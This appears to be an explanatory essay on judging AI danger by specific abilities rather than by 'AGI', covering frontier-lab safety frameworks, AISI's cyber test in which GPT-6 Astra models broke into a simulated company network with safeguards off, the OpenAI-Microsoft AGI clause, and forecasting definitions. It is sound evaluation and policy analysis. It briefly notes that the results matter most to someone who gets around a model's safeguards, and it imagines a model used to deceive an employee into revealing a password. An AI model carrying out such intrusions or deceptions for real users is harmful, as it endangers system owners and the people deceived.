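AI companies already judge some dangers without asking whether a model is generally intelligent. Sarma and colleagues describe the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which require stronger protections once a model has a specified dangerous ability. These abilities usually involve cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research. Each company defines the abilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before it continues development or releases the model.

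OpenAI's framework has two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general aim.

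OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. When it first tested GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests convinced the company that the model was Critical, so it delayed the release.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides independent evidence from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier networks each contained a weakness that its staff had planted for models to find, but in this one the models had to find a way in that nobody had planned. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

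| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

On AISI's test networks, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior there before. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network did so only in April. AISI concluded that the new results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

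Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding all twelve times. But every attack was on the same network, whereas part of OpenAI's definition refers to "many" real systems. AISI also mistakenly gave the models more initial access than it intended, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do with them. The results are more relevant to someone who steals a model or gets around its safeguards.

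None of this required a definition of intelligence. People can agree that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this computer network even if they disagree about whether it understands networks.

### Rules that depend on AGI

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, depended on a much vaguer threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how it changed:

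| Date of terms | What the companies agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. |
| 2023 (reported in 2024) | OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technological progress. |

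Microsoft would have lost valuable rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived, so OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute the announcement. The profit test at least gave them a number to check. The panel would have been more independent, but its members would still have had to choose among definitions that experts disagree about.

Under the April terms (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from its wording about technological progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that the clause has been removed.

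Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said that Astra qualified as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, with a great deal of money at stake, but such a declaration no longer affected the payments under the new terms. The Critical rating, by contrast, had already delayed the model's release.

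### How definitions change forecasts

Governments that plan around the arrival of AGI have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The median estimates, 2047 and 2116, were 69 years apart. A year earlier, they had been 2060 and 2164.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation depends on businesses adopting the technology as well as on its invention. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do nearly every job. Much of the gap between the two dates therefore seems to come from the survey's wording, and a government that planned around either date would be relying on how a question was phrased.

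They recommend distinguishing three stages: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it noticeably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The stages need different responses. Retraining programmes can wait for evidence of lost jobs, but security measures should respond to the first stage, because an ability to attack networks can do harm before many people have it. In exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

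Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make planners reconsider, instead of giving a date for AGI. These include AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The second would need a way to measure "half", but both are easier to recognise than AGI.

### Who benefits from the word

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the vagueness of "AGI" is useful to the people who promote the term. Alex Hanna is a sociologist, and Emily Bender is one of the linguists behind the octopus thought experiment. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of those trying to build it, and that the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They say promises of AGI help to justify huge investments and weaker regulation, and cite Stargate, an American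 project to build AI infrastructure, and a vote by the US House of Representatives for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They also think talk of AGI draws attention away from present problems. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has suggested not worrying about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

Hanna and Bender's account of the incentives is persuasive, and the history of the Microsoft contract supports it. But people can exaggerate a technology for profit even when it is dangerous, and tobacco companies played down a danger for profit. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which is hard to reconcile with the results on Zero Energy.

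Judging danger by particular abilities instead of AGI leaves less room for exaggeration, because an outsider can test whether a model can break into a network. But companies still have incentives to exaggerate. A rating of Critical may impress customers, and companies write their own frameworks, decide when a model has crossed a threshold and can change the thresholds later. AISI's tests are valuable partly because it doesn't sell models.

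### What a list of dangerous abilities may miss

A company can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. Companies test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons because people already feared them. A capable system might find a way to do great harm that nobody would think to test for, just as nobody in 1900 would have tested a physicist for the ability to design a nuclear weapon.

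A list may also miss dangerous combinations. A model could fall just short of the threshold for hacking but be fairly good at deceiving people. A patient attacker could make up for the model's weaker hacking by using it to persuade an employee to reveal a password. Hundreds of agents may also together cross a threshold that none of them reaches alone, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests.

The frameworks mainly measure what a model *can* do. The harm it does also depends on its goals and how much access people give it. Knight Capital's trading software would have passed any test for dangerous abilities, but it lost a fortune because the firm had connected it to the stock market. No single test would detect a society's growing dependence on systems it can no longer safely switch off.

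Finally, a test measures only what a model can do on the day of the test. Users can later connect the model to new tools or train it further, and a model that learns quickly may acquire a dangerous ability it lacked at release. If two models had identical results on every test of dangerous abilities, the one that learned unfamiliar tasks from a few examples would therefore need retesting much sooner. To identify that model, a company would have to measure something close to what Chollet means by intelligence.
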